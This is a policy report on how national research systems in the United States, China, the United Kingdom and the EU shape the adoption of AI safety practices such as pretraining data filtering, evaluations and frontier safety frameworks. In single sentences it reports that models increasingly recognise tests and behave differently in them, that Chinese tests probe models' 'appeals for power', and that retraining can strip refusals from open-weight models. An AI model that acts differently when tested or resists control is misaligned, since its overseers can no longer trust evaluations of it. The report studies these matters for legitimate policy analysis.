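# How national research systems shape the spread of AI safety practices: the United States, China, the United Kingdom and the European Union

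## What counts as a research system and as an AI safety practice

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Universities, AI companies, government laboratories and charities all do this work, and the connections between them vary a good deal from country to country. Scholars of innovation use the term "national innovation system" for a country's companies, universities, public bodies and rules, together with the links through which knowledge moves between them. The United States, China, the United Kingdom and the European Union (not a country, but it makes AI law for its members) have rather different systems. It is an open question whether those differences affect where researchers do safety work, whether their results end up in the models people use, and how well governments can cooperate.

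### One method on its way to a product

Language models learn from enormous collections of text, some of which covers dangerous topics, such as how to make a virus spread more easily. A developer can train the model to refuse dangerous questions. But if the developer publishes the model's trained parameters for anyone to download, making it an open-weight model, a user can remove the refusals with a little retraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried removing the dangerous text before training began. The ten authors came from a University of Oxford group, the UK's state-run AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, a nonprofit.

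The filtering software flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words. More than 90% of documents passed this check. In the fuller version of the filter, a small classifier then screened the flagged documents and removed those with biology that might help someone build a weapon. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. Models of 6.9 billion parameters, trained on the filtered text, withstood 10,000 steps of hostile retraining, with no observed loss in unrelated abilities. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. However, a model that never learned the dangerous facts can still use them if somebody pastes them into the prompt or lets it search for them.

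For this method to change a product, people outside the research group have to act. Somebody who chooses training data at an AI company must hear of the method and believe that it works. That is fairly easy because the code and models are online. Adopting the method is harder. The filter costs little, but it works only on a model that has not been trained yet, so the company must wait for its next big training run. Somebody also has to find out whether the result holds for a model 400 times as large. Then a manager has to decide that a model which knows less biology is still worth releasing. Professors cannot make that decision, and a ministry can do so only if the law gives it the power.

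Something close to this has since happened in China. In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model of about 3 trillion parameters. The company said it did not want to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). A month later the Chinese developer Z.AI and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, recommended data filtering in joint guidance for open-weight developers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), as the guidance is called, cites *Deep Ignorance*, published fifteen months earlier, as evidence. That does not prove that Moonshot took the idea from *Deep Ignorance*. The American developer Anthropic published its own filtering study in the same month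 as that paper, and Moonshot's engineers could have thought of filtering themselves.

### Actors and links

Five kinds of actor matter along this route. Universities train researchers and publish results, but they can seldom afford to train a frontier model (one at or near the highest level of ability). Companies can, and they choose what goes into the models they sell. State laboratories do research or testing with public money. Ministries and regulators set priorities, hand out funds, and can give orders where a statute backs them. Independent nonprofits such as EleutherAI do research without a commercial product to protect.

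Some organisations fit more than one of these categories, especially in China. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of government-linked Chinese bodies, describes the Shanghai AI Lab as a state-backed institution that supports the country's AI industry and runs a widely used platform for testing models. The survey also covers CAICT, a think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology that tests models and leads an alliance of the companies that make them. Z.AI grew out of technology transfer from Tsinghua University.

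Each type of link transfers something different. Grants provide money and usually give the funder some say over the topic. Hiring spreads unwritten know-how, and a researcher can belong to two institutions at once. *Deep Ignorance*, for example, lists both Oxford and the state institute as affiliations for Xander Davies and Yarin Gal. Joint papers share results among several institutions. Contracts and agreements can give outsiders access to a company's models, as when the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements on research and testing with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024.

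Standards are a slower link, and a committee's membership can show which institutions are in contact with each other. According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #26*, the director of the Shanghai AI Lab chairs a Chinese AI safety standards group that first met in March 2026. His vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national computer emergency response team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state security-testing centre. Law is the only link that is compulsory for companies.

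### Four kinds of safety practice

A safety practice is a repeatable way of making an AI system less likely to cause serious harm. It helps to sort these practices by who can use them.

Training methods, such as data filtering, alter the model itself. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also lists reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer its further training, and adversarial training, in which developers attack a model and train it to resist. Only someone who trains models can use these methods. Filters that screen questions and answers while a model is running are related, since engineers build them too, but anyone who holds the model's weights can switch them off.

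Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Outsiders can run them if they have access to the model, and anyone can access an open-weight model. In 2026, British and American government testers jointly examined Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. Reassuring test results deserve more suspicion than alarming ones because models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them, as Bengio and colleagues note.

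Organisational rules bind the developer's staff. The best-known are frontier safety frameworks, published policies that specify which safeguards a model must have if it shows certain dangerous abilities. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. The wording of a framework is easy to copy, but similar wording can carry different commitments. Under the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, OpenAI had to add safeguards and security controls to a model rated "High", Microsoft had to review it further and mitigate the risks, and Meta could not release it.

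Disclosure means telling outsiders what the developer did, for example in a "system card" that describes a model's training, test results and limits. It prevents little harm by itself, but it lets regulators, rivals and researchers see whether the other practices are in place. Legislators have also found it the easiest kind of practice to require. The EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 both require developers to share some information about risks.

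### Research, adoption and reduced risk

Research on a practice, its use by developers and its effect on safety are separate matters, and people often take evidence of one as evidence of another.

Publication counts measure research, but they don't show whether a country's companies apply it, and they leave out careful work that companies don't publish. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, ranks organisations by their English-language articles on AI safety. Its *AI safety* page for 2019–2024 lists Carnegie Mellon, Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, MIT and Stanford at the top, none of which is a leading seller of AI models. ETO warns against using article counts alone to judge which countries are ahead.

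Developers can also adopt a safety practice before research has tested it. Those who build biological AI models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, rely on data filtering as their main safeguard. The Evo 2 model's training data, for instance, leaves out viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants. Yet *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes the method's resistance to tampering as still untested in such models, and the evidence for that resistance came from models trained on ordinary text.

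Reduced risk is the hardest to show, as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro illustrates. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports scores from the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the previous model, K3. The practice worked in the sense that Moonshot released a weaker hacking tool than it could have, but that tool was still far stronger than K3. Attackers could also turn to a rival open model from DeepSeek, which scored 85.7% on the same test.

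Laws and company policies pose the same problem on a larger scale. Bengio and colleagues call the effectiveness of frontier safety frameworks uncertain, partly because there is no standard outside audit of them. They also think it is too early to tell how the new transparency laws affect either practice or harm.

### What "safety" covers

Counts of safety research also depend on the definition of safety. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* uses a deliberately broad one: research that helps AI systems do their intended job in the real world with few bad side effects. This includes work on robustness against odd or hostile inputs, explainability, unwanted bias and alignment with human intentions. The definition excludes most work on privacy-preserving machine learning and much public policy research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 articles for 2018–2023 under this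 definition. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from ETO's parent body CSET, has a narrower focus on unintended behaviour in AI systems.

What counts as AI safety can change between editions of the same report. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition drops them to concentrate on risks from the most capable AI systems, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. A paper on racial bias in credit scoring, which ETO counts as safety research, was therefore within the report's scope in 2025 but is outside it now.

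Translation adds another difficulty because Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. English speakers tend to use "safety" for harm in general and "security" when they have an attacker in mind, as Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains. That piece was prompted by the UK institute's decision to replace "safety" with "security" in its name. Translators of Chinese documents have to choose between the two words. DataGuidance's news item *China* (2024) uses "safety" in its headline about an official framework and "security" in the framework's title a line later.

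Chinese and foreign safety tests also measure different things. CAICT's tests have covered gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality", a category under which Chinese officials may object to content that British officials would accept. They have also covered what *Chinese AISI Counterparts* translates as "appeals for rights" and the newsletter *ChinAI #343* as "Appeal for power", apparently as a sign that a model might resist human control. By early 2025 CAICT's published update dealt only with hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods. According to the summary in *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT's own comparison found that foreign tests lean towards frontier risks and malicious use, and Chinese tests towards compliance with domestic law, policy and values. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) is harsher, arguing that parts of what the Chinese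 state means by AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. A high score on a Chinese safety test may thus be a good measure of political obedience but a very poor one of cyberweapons risk, and an American score for cyber risk is just as uninformative about bias.

### The four systems in outline

In the United States, private companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train the strongest models. The main government body that tests models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST and succeeded the US AI Safety Institute. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the original American, British and Japanese institutes had no regulatory powers. Binding rules written specifically for frontier AI come from states, notably California, while federal agencies can regulate developers through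 general powers such as export control.

China's leading developers are also companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI. When Moonshot released K3 in July 2026, Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) judged that, if the model's claimed results held up, Chinese firms could build open-weight models in the same class as Anthropic's and OpenAI's. The wider system includes CAICT, state-backed laboratories and a national standards committee, TC260. *ChinAI #351* reports that CAICT launched a new round of safety evaluations for 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China leads on controls. Well-connected individuals also matter. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) names Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, among the people behind China's AI safety association.

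The United Kingdom has a strong institute for testing AI models but few large developers. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. Araujo and colleagues estimate that the British institute had around £100 million in funding and dozens of researchers in 2024, while its American counterpart had $10 million and about a dozen staff. The British institute relies on developers' agreement or open weights for access to models.

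The European Union largely writes rules for models that others train. Most of the largest companies that have signed its code of practice for general-purpose AI are American, and the best-known European developer is Mistral AI of France. The EU's AI Office, which opened in 2024, has a safety unit and tests models, but it is also a regulator under the AI Act.

| System | Who trains frontier models | Who tests them, besides developers | Who can compel developers |
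|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies | CAISI | California, on disclosure; federal agencies through general powers |
| China | Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.AI and other companies | CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab | Cyberspace Administration and other state bodies |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind, under American ownership | AI Security Institute | Existing regulators within their own fields; the institute cannot |
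| European Union | Few companies; Mistral AI is the best known | AI Office | AI Office, under the AI Act |

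## What innovation-systems theory predicts about the spread of safety practices

The four systems differ in who trains AI models, who tests them and who can give orders to developers. Economists have studied for about forty years whether such differences affect how new technology arises and spreads. Most of their evidence comes from manufacturing, and the classic texts predate modern AI, so deriving predictions about safety practices from them takes some interpretation.

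### Where the theory came from

In 1841 the German economist Friedrich List argued that free trade would preserve Britain's lead, and that a country trying to catch up needed its government to build infrastructure. The British economist Christopher Freeman drew on List in a 1982 paper that contains the first known use of the phrase "national system of innovation". His 1987 book on Japan, *Technology Policy and Economic Performance*, made the concept widely known. In it he defined a national system as the public and private institutions whose interactions "initiate, import, modify and diffuse new technologies", a definition that covers adopting and spreading technologies as well as inventing them.

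*China's catching-up in Artificial Intelligence* (Lundvall and Rikap, 2022) summarises Freeman's explanation of Japan's success. Japanese companies learned from abroad through trade, overseas investment and taking foreign products apart, and this knowledge was useful because people in Japan could apply it. Trade policy and close ties among Japanese companies kept most foreign investors out. Freeman also credited the state, the education system and the labour market.

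Bengt-Åke Lundvall of Aalborg University focused on how knowledge passes between organisations. *National Systems of Innovation* (1992), which he edited, centres on the relationship between the producers and users of a technology. Producers know what is technically possible, and users know what goes wrong in practice. They learn from each other through repeated contact, which builds trust and a common vocabulary. Lundvall thought national borders matter mainly because a shared language, legal system and location make that contact easier.

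Lundvall's later essay *Innovation System Research* distinguishes between learning from science and learning by doing, using and interacting. It illustrates learning by doing with Adam Smith's story of a boy whose job was to open and shut a valve on an early steam engine. The boy tied the valve's handle to another part of the machine so that it worked by itself and he could go and play. Staff at an AI company learn in a similar way when they adjust a chatbot's safeguards after watching people try to misuse it. University researchers seldom see these attempts, so they have to invent their own attacks.

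The American economist Richard Nelson led a comparison of fifteen countries, published in 1993. He defined a national system more narrowly than Freeman had, as the institutions whose interactions determine how innovative a country's own companies are. It is hard to say whether Google DeepMind counts as British or American under that definition.

In *The Dynamics of Innovation* (2000), Henry Etzkowitz and Loet Leydesdorff gave universities a larger part and described several ways of arranging universities, industry and government. The state may direct universities and industry, as in the Soviet Union, or all three may keep to separate roles. Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff thought most countries were trying to reach a "triple helix", in which the roles overlap. Universities start companies, companies do academic research, and hybrid organisations form between them. China's AI sector has much of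 this overlap, despite the strength of the state. The Shanghai AI Lab is a hybrid organisation, and Z.AI came out of a university.

Lundvall accepts that the triple helix describes the links between science and technology, but objects to treating it as a complete theory of innovation because it leaves out what people learn on the job. He thinks this narrow view also produces puzzles such as the "European paradox", the supposed failure of good European science to become good European products. His objection matters for AI safety because university papers and joint authors are much easier to count than what a company's engineers learned from recent attacks.

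### Why organisations adopt a practice

An organisation can ignore useful knowledge that is free for anyone to read. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) that a company's ability to recognise, take in and apply outside knowledge depends on what it already knows. A company's own research therefore produces both new findings and staff who can understand other people's findings. The effect builds up over time, so a company that neglects a field early on may later fail to notice important developments in it. Hiring one expert may not help much, because colleagues in other departments must know enough to act on the expert's advice. To try data filtering, for instance, a company needs both someone who can judge the published results and data engineers who can follow that person's advice.

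*The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, gives three reasons why organisations in the same field come to look alike. Governments and other powerful bodies compel them to adopt certain practices. Organisations copy others that seem successful, especially when nobody is sure what works. And professionals who share training and networks carry the same ideas of good practice from job to job. A practice can spread in any of these ways without being effective. A developer may publish a frontier safety framework because a law demands one, because its rivals have one, or because its safety staff came from a company that had one.

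Governments can influence adoption without compelling it, and Henry Ergas distinguished two ways of doing so in *Does Technology Policy Matter?* (1987). Mission-oriented governments concentrate money on a few large projects of national importance, usually through a central agency and a small number of companies. Ergas put the United States, Britain and France in this group. Germany, Switzerland and Sweden had diffusion-oriented policies, spending on technical education, industrial standards and cooperative research, which help many companies make small improvements. Japan had some of both. These labels describe the technology policies of the 1980s and may not fit the same countries' AI policies today.

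### Ding on China's "diffusion deficit"

In the best-known argument about diffusion and AI, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding distinguishes a country's capacity to produce breakthroughs from its capacity to spread them through the economy. A country has a "diffusion deficit" if it is much better at producing breakthroughs than at spreading them. *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024) argues that most assessments of China give too little weight to diffusion. It compares China with the Soviet Union, whose technological strength many observers overestimated after the Second World War because they looked mainly at its innovations.

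Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, which is testimony to a US Senate committee, sets out the indicators:

| Indicator | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Universities employing at least one researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference, 2020–21 | 159 | 29 |
| AI papers with both university and company authors, 2015–19 | More than twice China's number | Less than half the American number |
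| Companies' average rate of cloud computing adoption, 2018 | Over 85% | Less than half the American rate |
| World rank for access to and use of information technology, 2017 | 16th | 83rd |
| Average world rank on innovation indicators, 2020 | 11.9 | 13.8 |
| Average world rank on diffusion indicators, 2020 | 26.9 | 47.2 |

The last two rows come from the Global Innovation Index. Ding grouped some of its components under innovation and others under diffusion, then averaged each country's ranks within each group. For example, he counted the quality of a country's top three universities as innovation and links between universities and businesses as diffusion. The two countries are almost level on innovation but about twenty places apart on diffusion. Another researcher might have grouped the components differently, and averages of ranks are crude, but the gap is large.

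Lundvall and Rikap report a pattern that fits Ding's argument. Universities write the most AI papers in both the United States and China, but companies come second in the United States, with 19.2% of the total, while government bodies come second in China. But Lundvall and Rikap also cite a 2021 report that ranked China first in the world for AI adoption. China's rank evidently depends a lot on whether one counts people paying by phone or factories running industrial software.

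When Ding testified, he put Chinese language models years behind American ones. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), the gap narrowed dramatically in 2025, and China is now counting on open models and rapid deployment throughout its economy. The government's AI+ Initiative, launched in December 2024, is meant to repeat an earlier campaign to bring the internet into traditional industries, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Official figures reported in ThePrint's *China's AI Push has scale. But substance?* put the number of generative AI users in China at 515 million by June 2025, up 266 million in six months, but the article notes that the figures do not show whether people use it for productive work. Ding's November 2024 essay in the China Leadership Monitor still found a significant "implementation gap" between Chinese advances in AI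 and their widespread use.

Some of these indicators are much more useful than others for studying safety practices. Ding asks whether AI will raise productivity across an economy, which requires adoption by hundreds of thousands of ordinary businesses, whereas a practice such as data filtering needs to reach perhaps a few dozen developers. We can infer almost nothing about whether those developers will adopt data filtering from the average Chinese company's use of cloud computing. Joint papers by university and company researchers are more relevant, as is the number of universities that can train competent AI researchers, though neither measures safety research in particular.

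Faster diffusion of AI also does not guarantee faster diffusion of safety practices. If a government gets AI into every factory and hospital but safeguards lag behind, the country could close Ding's diffusion deficit and have more accidents.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a debate about Ding's book, raises other difficulties. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want to know in advance which institutions make diffusion work. Otherwise, a country's institutions can be declared effective simply because a technology spread there. The historian Victor Seow asks who decides what counts as successful uptake, and points out that technologies need upkeep after they spread. Upkeep is especially important for safety practices, because a developer that filtered the data for one model has to do it again for the next and can quietly stop.

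### Practices that mainly protect other people

The theories so far were built largely around innovations that make money. Cohen and Levinthal wrote about applying knowledge "to commercial ends", and Lundvall's 1992 book defines a national system in terms of "economically useful" knowledge. But when a developer makes its chatbot refuse to help somebody make a pathogen, the benefit goes to the public, while the developer pays for the work and may lose some legitimate customers in biology.

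Economists have studied this problem in clean technology. An inventor of any useful technology may lose some of the reward because others copy it. With a filter for a factory chimney, the factory that buys it also gets little of the benefit, because the clean air goes to everyone downwind. Research subsidies help with the copying problem, but they don't make factory owners want the filter. Similarly, a government that funded a great deal of AI safety research and did nothing else might get excellent papers without any change in products.

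The history of the field suggests that supply alone is not enough to drive innovation, so weak demand matters. Lundvall recounts that in 1966 Jacob Schmookler used data on inventions to show that they flourish where demand is strong and growing. Later scholars concluded that supply and demand both drive innovation. The innovation-systems approach grew partly out of dissatisfaction with Joseph Schumpeter's assumption that buyers would adjust to whatever entrepreneurs offered.

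Freeman had seen the problem years before he wrote about Japan. In 1974 he argued that policy should direct research towards social welfare (quoted in Godin, 2010). He wanted a mechanism for "stimulating, monitoring and regulating innovation", and said that no country had one. Parrilli and Lu (2026) describe a more recent effort to rebuild the framework around "missions" such as climate change and global health. The theory can therefore include public benefits, but it describes commercial mechanisms best.

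Politics makes the difficulty worse. Daniel Drezner complains in the debate on Ding's book that the theory is "devoid of politics". Ding replies that diffusion policies benefit dispersed interests, whereas a policy to dominate one industry benefits a smaller and more obvious group. Protection from an AI-assisted epidemic is a very dispersed benefit, while the costs of providing it fall on a few rich companies with a strong interest in the details of the law.

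Developers do have some private reasons to adopt safety practices. Training a model on people's judgements of its answers makes it more pleasant to use as well as less likely to give harmful advice. Business customers dislike chatbots that embarrass them, and a company whose model contributes to a disaster can expect lawsuits. A company that bears the cost of a safety practice would also like its competitors to bear it, so it has a reason to publish the method, and perhaps to lobby for a law requiring it. This incentive is absent for ordinary profitable inventions, which help competitors when given away. The strength of these motives probably varies a lot from one practice to another, so it would be a mistake to treat "AI safety" as a single innovation that spreads at one speed.

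### Five predictions

None of the theorists above made predictions about the spread of AI safety practices. The five predictions below are inferences from their work, and evidence could count against each of them.

1. **A practice devised inside a developer reaches that company's products sooner, and other companies later, than a practice devised at a university.** This is an inference from Lundvall's account of users and producers. Inside a company, the researchers and the product engineers can meet every day and test the practice on the real model. Outsiders must wait for publication and then manage without the unwritten details. University practices that entered products just as quickly would count against the prediction. A fair test has to allow for the choice of topic, because companies tend to research what they already intend to use. It also has to separate secrecy from incomprehension: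 if a company publishes promptly and its rivals still take two years, secrecy is not the main cause.

2. **Developers with their own safety researchers adopt outside practices sooner, and the gap between a country's research and its products is widest where companies employ few such people.** Cohen and Levinthal's work supports this inference about companies, and Ding's indicators extend it to countries. It implies a wider gap in China than in the United States, provided that Chinese companies really do have fewer safety researchers. The difference should be largest for training methods, which require the most knowledge to use, and smallest for documents. Moonshot's data filtering in 2026 is an early reason for caution. If the idea did come from abroad, it took little more than a year to arrive.

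3. **Where a government works mainly with a few leading developers, practices reach those companies and not many others; where it invests in standards, training and shared tools, more companies adopt them but in weaker forms.** This inference adapts Ergas's distinction. The natural test is to compare large and small developers under the same government. For some risks, reaching the few leaders might be enough. But smaller developers may release models of similar ability within months, and then the rest of the field matters as well.

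4. **Practices that also please customers spread without help from governments, while practices that mainly protect outsiders, and cost something, spread only as far as law, public pressure or employees' convictions push them.** The inference comes from Schmookler's findings on demand and from the economics of clean technology. Widespread voluntary use of a costly practice that customers do not notice would be strong evidence against it. Since companies may act to avoid a law that they see coming, "voluntary" needs careful handling.

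5. **Documents spread faster than the conduct that they describe.** DiMaggio and Powell's work implies that an organisation under pressure will first adopt whatever outsiders can see. A policy on a website is visible, whereas few people can check how a company handled a worrying test result. If this is right, frontier safety frameworks will become more alike even where tests of released models show large differences in safeguards. Models should differ less among companies whose staff share training, conferences and former employers, because professional norms affect what people do as well as what they publish.

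Some of these predictions conflict. A disclosure law should spread documents quickly to every developer it covers, which would increase adoption but might not reduce risk. The incentive to make competitors bear the same costs could also shorten the delay that outsiders face under the first prediction.

The timescale is a further problem. Drezner and colleagues discuss lags of decades between the arrival of a technology such as electricity and its effect on productivity, whereas AI developers release new models every few months. A safety practice that took twenty years to spread would be quick by historical standards, but too late to make this year's models safer.

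### Companies, countries and the wider world

Lundvall himself has helped make the case against treating the nation as the unit of analysis. Lundvall and Rikap use the term "corporate innovation system" for an international network that a leading company organises. The company sets the general direction and the results it wants, and draws on universities and smaller firms in many countries. Alibaba's research arm, for instance, had two laboratories in China, three in the United States, one in Israel and one in Singapore. If most knowledge moves within networks like this, comparing countries may miss the main routes by which it spreads. A safety method could go from London to California inside Google without passing through any link between the British and American research systems.

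To see how far these networks extend, the two economists collected the scientific publications of Alibaba, Tencent, Google, Amazon and Microsoft up to 2019 from a large database. They found American co-authors on 37.1% of Alibaba's papers and 29.7% of Tencent's. Chinese co-authors appeared on 23.6% of Microsoft's papers, but only 8.7% of Amazon's and 5.4% of Google's. Microsoft had worked with authors from 111 countries, compared with 33 for Alibaba and 26 for Tencent.

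Much of the reply comes from the same data. Lundvall and Rikap listed each company's ten most frequent partners for 2014–2019, and most were from its home country. All ten of Google's were American. Eight of Alibaba's were Chinese, and the other two were Microsoft and a university in Singapore. Chinese regulation had helped to create the Chinese companies by limiting foreign competition on the internet, and it could still restrain them. The government stopped the stock market launch of Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group, shortly before it was due. Lundvall and Rikap conclude that companies and national systems evolve together. In *The 'National System of Innovation' in Historical Perspective*, Freeman (1995) had made a similar case against early enthusiasm about globalisation. International connections were growing, he argued, but companies still depended heavily on national schools,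 laboratories and government policies.

These figures are limited evidence about AI safety. They cover research of every kind, stop before the first popular chatbots, and omit both unpublished work and newer developers such as Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot. A joint paper also shows only that people worked together. Alibaba and Zhejiang University had a joint institute and a strategic agreement, yet by May 2021 they had applied for no joint patents. Lundvall and Rikap see this as typical of how large technology companies keep ownership of what their networks produce.

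Law also makes the nation important, though in a way that the older theory does not quite capture. A government can bind companies that sell within its territory, wherever they do their research, so the EU's AI Act applies to American developers. A safety practice may therefore be shaped by research in one place, adopted through a company's decision in another and required by law in a third. One country may also try to set standards for all the others. Zhu, Sinkkonen and Mattlin, in *Strategic technology competition revisited*, explain China's pursuit of international AI standards by the role of standardisation in its national innovation system.

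Evidence can help decide between the rival units of analysis. If national systems matter most, developers in one country should resemble each other more than they resemble foreign developers of similar size. Large differences between companies in one country would suggest that the company is the better unit. If developers everywhere adopt the same practices at about the same time, the best unit may be the worldwide community of AI researchers, who read the same papers within days of each other.

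### The trouble with comparing four cases

The United States, China, the United Kingdom and the European Union differ in almost everything that might affect safety practices. Suppose that only five yes-or-no traits mattered: whether a place has domestically owned frontier developers, a strong state testing body, a binding law on advanced AI, state direction of its laboratories, and a research community that works mainly in English. These traits allow 32 combinations, of which the four cases can cover at most four. If China were slow to adopt some practice, researchers could not tell from this comparison whether the cause was state direction, language, a shortage of advanced chips or something else.

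*National Innovation Systems*, Nelson's retrospective on his 1993 study, describes a partial remedy, which was to sort countries into sets for comparison. Large rich countries such as Japan and Germany formed one set, and small rich ones with strong farming or natural resources, such as Denmark and Australia, formed another. This is not possible for AI because so few places have frontier developers. The United States and China are the obvious pair in size, but they have very different political systems. The United Kingdom and the European Union share much of their legal history, but the EU has 27 member states with their own universities and research budgets.

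The four cases also influence one another. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who pointed out in 1889 that two societies may share a custom because of borrowing. British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 together, so their work on that model does not provide two independent observations. When Chinese guidance recommends a filtering method and cites a paper from Oxford and a British state institute, it is unclear which national system deserves the credit.

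Even a well-studied case can support several explanations. Freeman used Japan's institutions to explain its success. Japan's economy then grew by only about 1% a year between 1990 and 2019, as David Kang notes in the debate on Ding's book. Ding holds that computers spread less widely through the Japanese economy than through the American one, while Kang puts more weight on Japan's smaller population and its reluctance to reform. All of these explanations fit the facts reasonably well, and each was offered after the events it explains.

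Tracking individual practices over time provides more evidence than comparing national averages, because four systems, a dozen or more developers and several practices yield many separate, dated decisions about whether to adopt. A law cannot explain why a company adopted a practice before its government showed any interest, but it is the first explanation to consider when several companies adopted the practice in the month the law took effect.

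## Publication and staffing counts: where safety research is done

Published papers are the easiest clue to where safety practices originate. The broadest count comes from ETO, a Georgetown data project whose definition of safety also includes explainability and bias. ETO ranks the United States first and China second, but the size of the gap depends a good deal on how it finds papers and which ones it cannot get.

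### How ETO finds safety papers

ETO trained a classifier, a program that sorts documents into categories, to imitate its staff's judgement. According to ETO's *Documentation* for its database, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety research or not. The team then wrote 83 sorting rules, most of them based on particular words or publication dates. It trained a statistical model on the rules' combined results, using the marked articles and 15,000 unmarked ones. ETO then ran the model on the English-language AI articles in its database of more than 280 million scholarly works.

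In a test against the staff's labels, 73.1% of the articles the model selected were safety research, and it found 79.8% of the safety research in the sample. The false positives and missed articles largely cancel out in the overall total, which would be about 9% too high if the same rates held everywhere, but they may not cancel out for each country. For example, a country that publishes a lot on the reliability of factory robots might get more than its share of false positives. A better model would only partly solve this, because people also disagree about what counts as safety research. When second readers labeled 256 of the articles, they agreed with the first reader 75% of the time.

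ETO assigns articles to countries by the authors' institutions, regardless of nationality. ETO's *Documentation* for its published tables gives the example of an article with one author in Texas and one in Tokyo, which counts once for the United States and once for Japan. ETO excludes articles with neither an English title nor an English abstract. It also has few Chinese-language articles because Chinese policies have made the data hard to obtain.

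### Output by country

ETO's figures for 2019–2024 imply a world total of about 56,000 safety articles. In the table, "highly cited" articles are the 10% most cited of each year's safety articles, and the last column shows the share of each country's safety articles that are highly cited.

| Country | Safety articles | Share of world total | Growth, 2019–2024 | Highly cited articles | Highly cited, as share of country's own |
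|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 1,643 | 13.9% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 916 | 13.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 264 | 10.2% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 313 | 12.7% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 100 | 4.3% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 177% | 230 | 19.4% |

The United States published 1.75 times as many articles as China over the whole period, but the gap was much smaller by the end. If output grew steadily in both countries, China published between 1,900 and 2,100 articles in 2024 and the United States about 2,500. If those trends continued, China could have caught up since then, or could still be some way behind.

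The European Union is harder to rank because ETO's table lists only countries. Germany, France and Italy together have 4,794 articles, nearly twice the British figure. That sum counts a joint German-French paper twice and leaves out the other 24 member states, so the EU total could be lower or higher.

Missing Chinese-language papers could explain some of China's deficit in safety, but they should affect other fields as well. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* gives shares for two of these fields over the same years. In research on autonomy, which includes self-driving vehicles, Chinese institutions appear on 19% of articles and American ones on 18%. In medical AI the figures are 15% and 21%. China does relatively worse in safety than in either field, which suggests that its researchers do give safety a smaller part of their effort. Safety is a small part of AI research everywhere,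 at about 2% of the total in ETO's 2018–2023 figures.

### Why the American share seems to have halved

ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* found American authors on 40% of safety articles from 2017–2022. The next edition found them on 30% of those from 2018–2023, and ETO's latest figure is 21%.

These figures are inconsistent, so they are not reliable evidence of a collapse. In the middle edition, 30% of roughly 45,000 articles is about 13,500 American ones. Moving the period forward by a year replaces 2018 with 2024, when American output was almost certainly higher, so the American total should have risen, but it fell to 11,829.

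ETO had changed its database in the meantime. According to ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, new software for matching authors to institutions added more than 3.5 million country affiliations. It also corrected old errors, which lowered some publication counts. ETO lost about 7% of its publications when it stopped using Web of Science, a commercial index, though it found the loss fairly even across regions and fields. Some real decline in the American share is likely because Chinese output was growing so much faster, but the size of that decline cannot be determined from these three figures.

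Even the current 21% is probably too low, because ETO's world total includes articles with no recorded country. The ten leading countries together account for at most 57% of that total. The ratio of two countries' article counts is therefore more reliable than either country's share of the world total.

### Highly cited papers

Counting only highly cited articles is a simple way to account for quality. Taking the top tenth of each year separately helps avoid undercounting China's articles, because more of them are recent and have had less time to collect citations.

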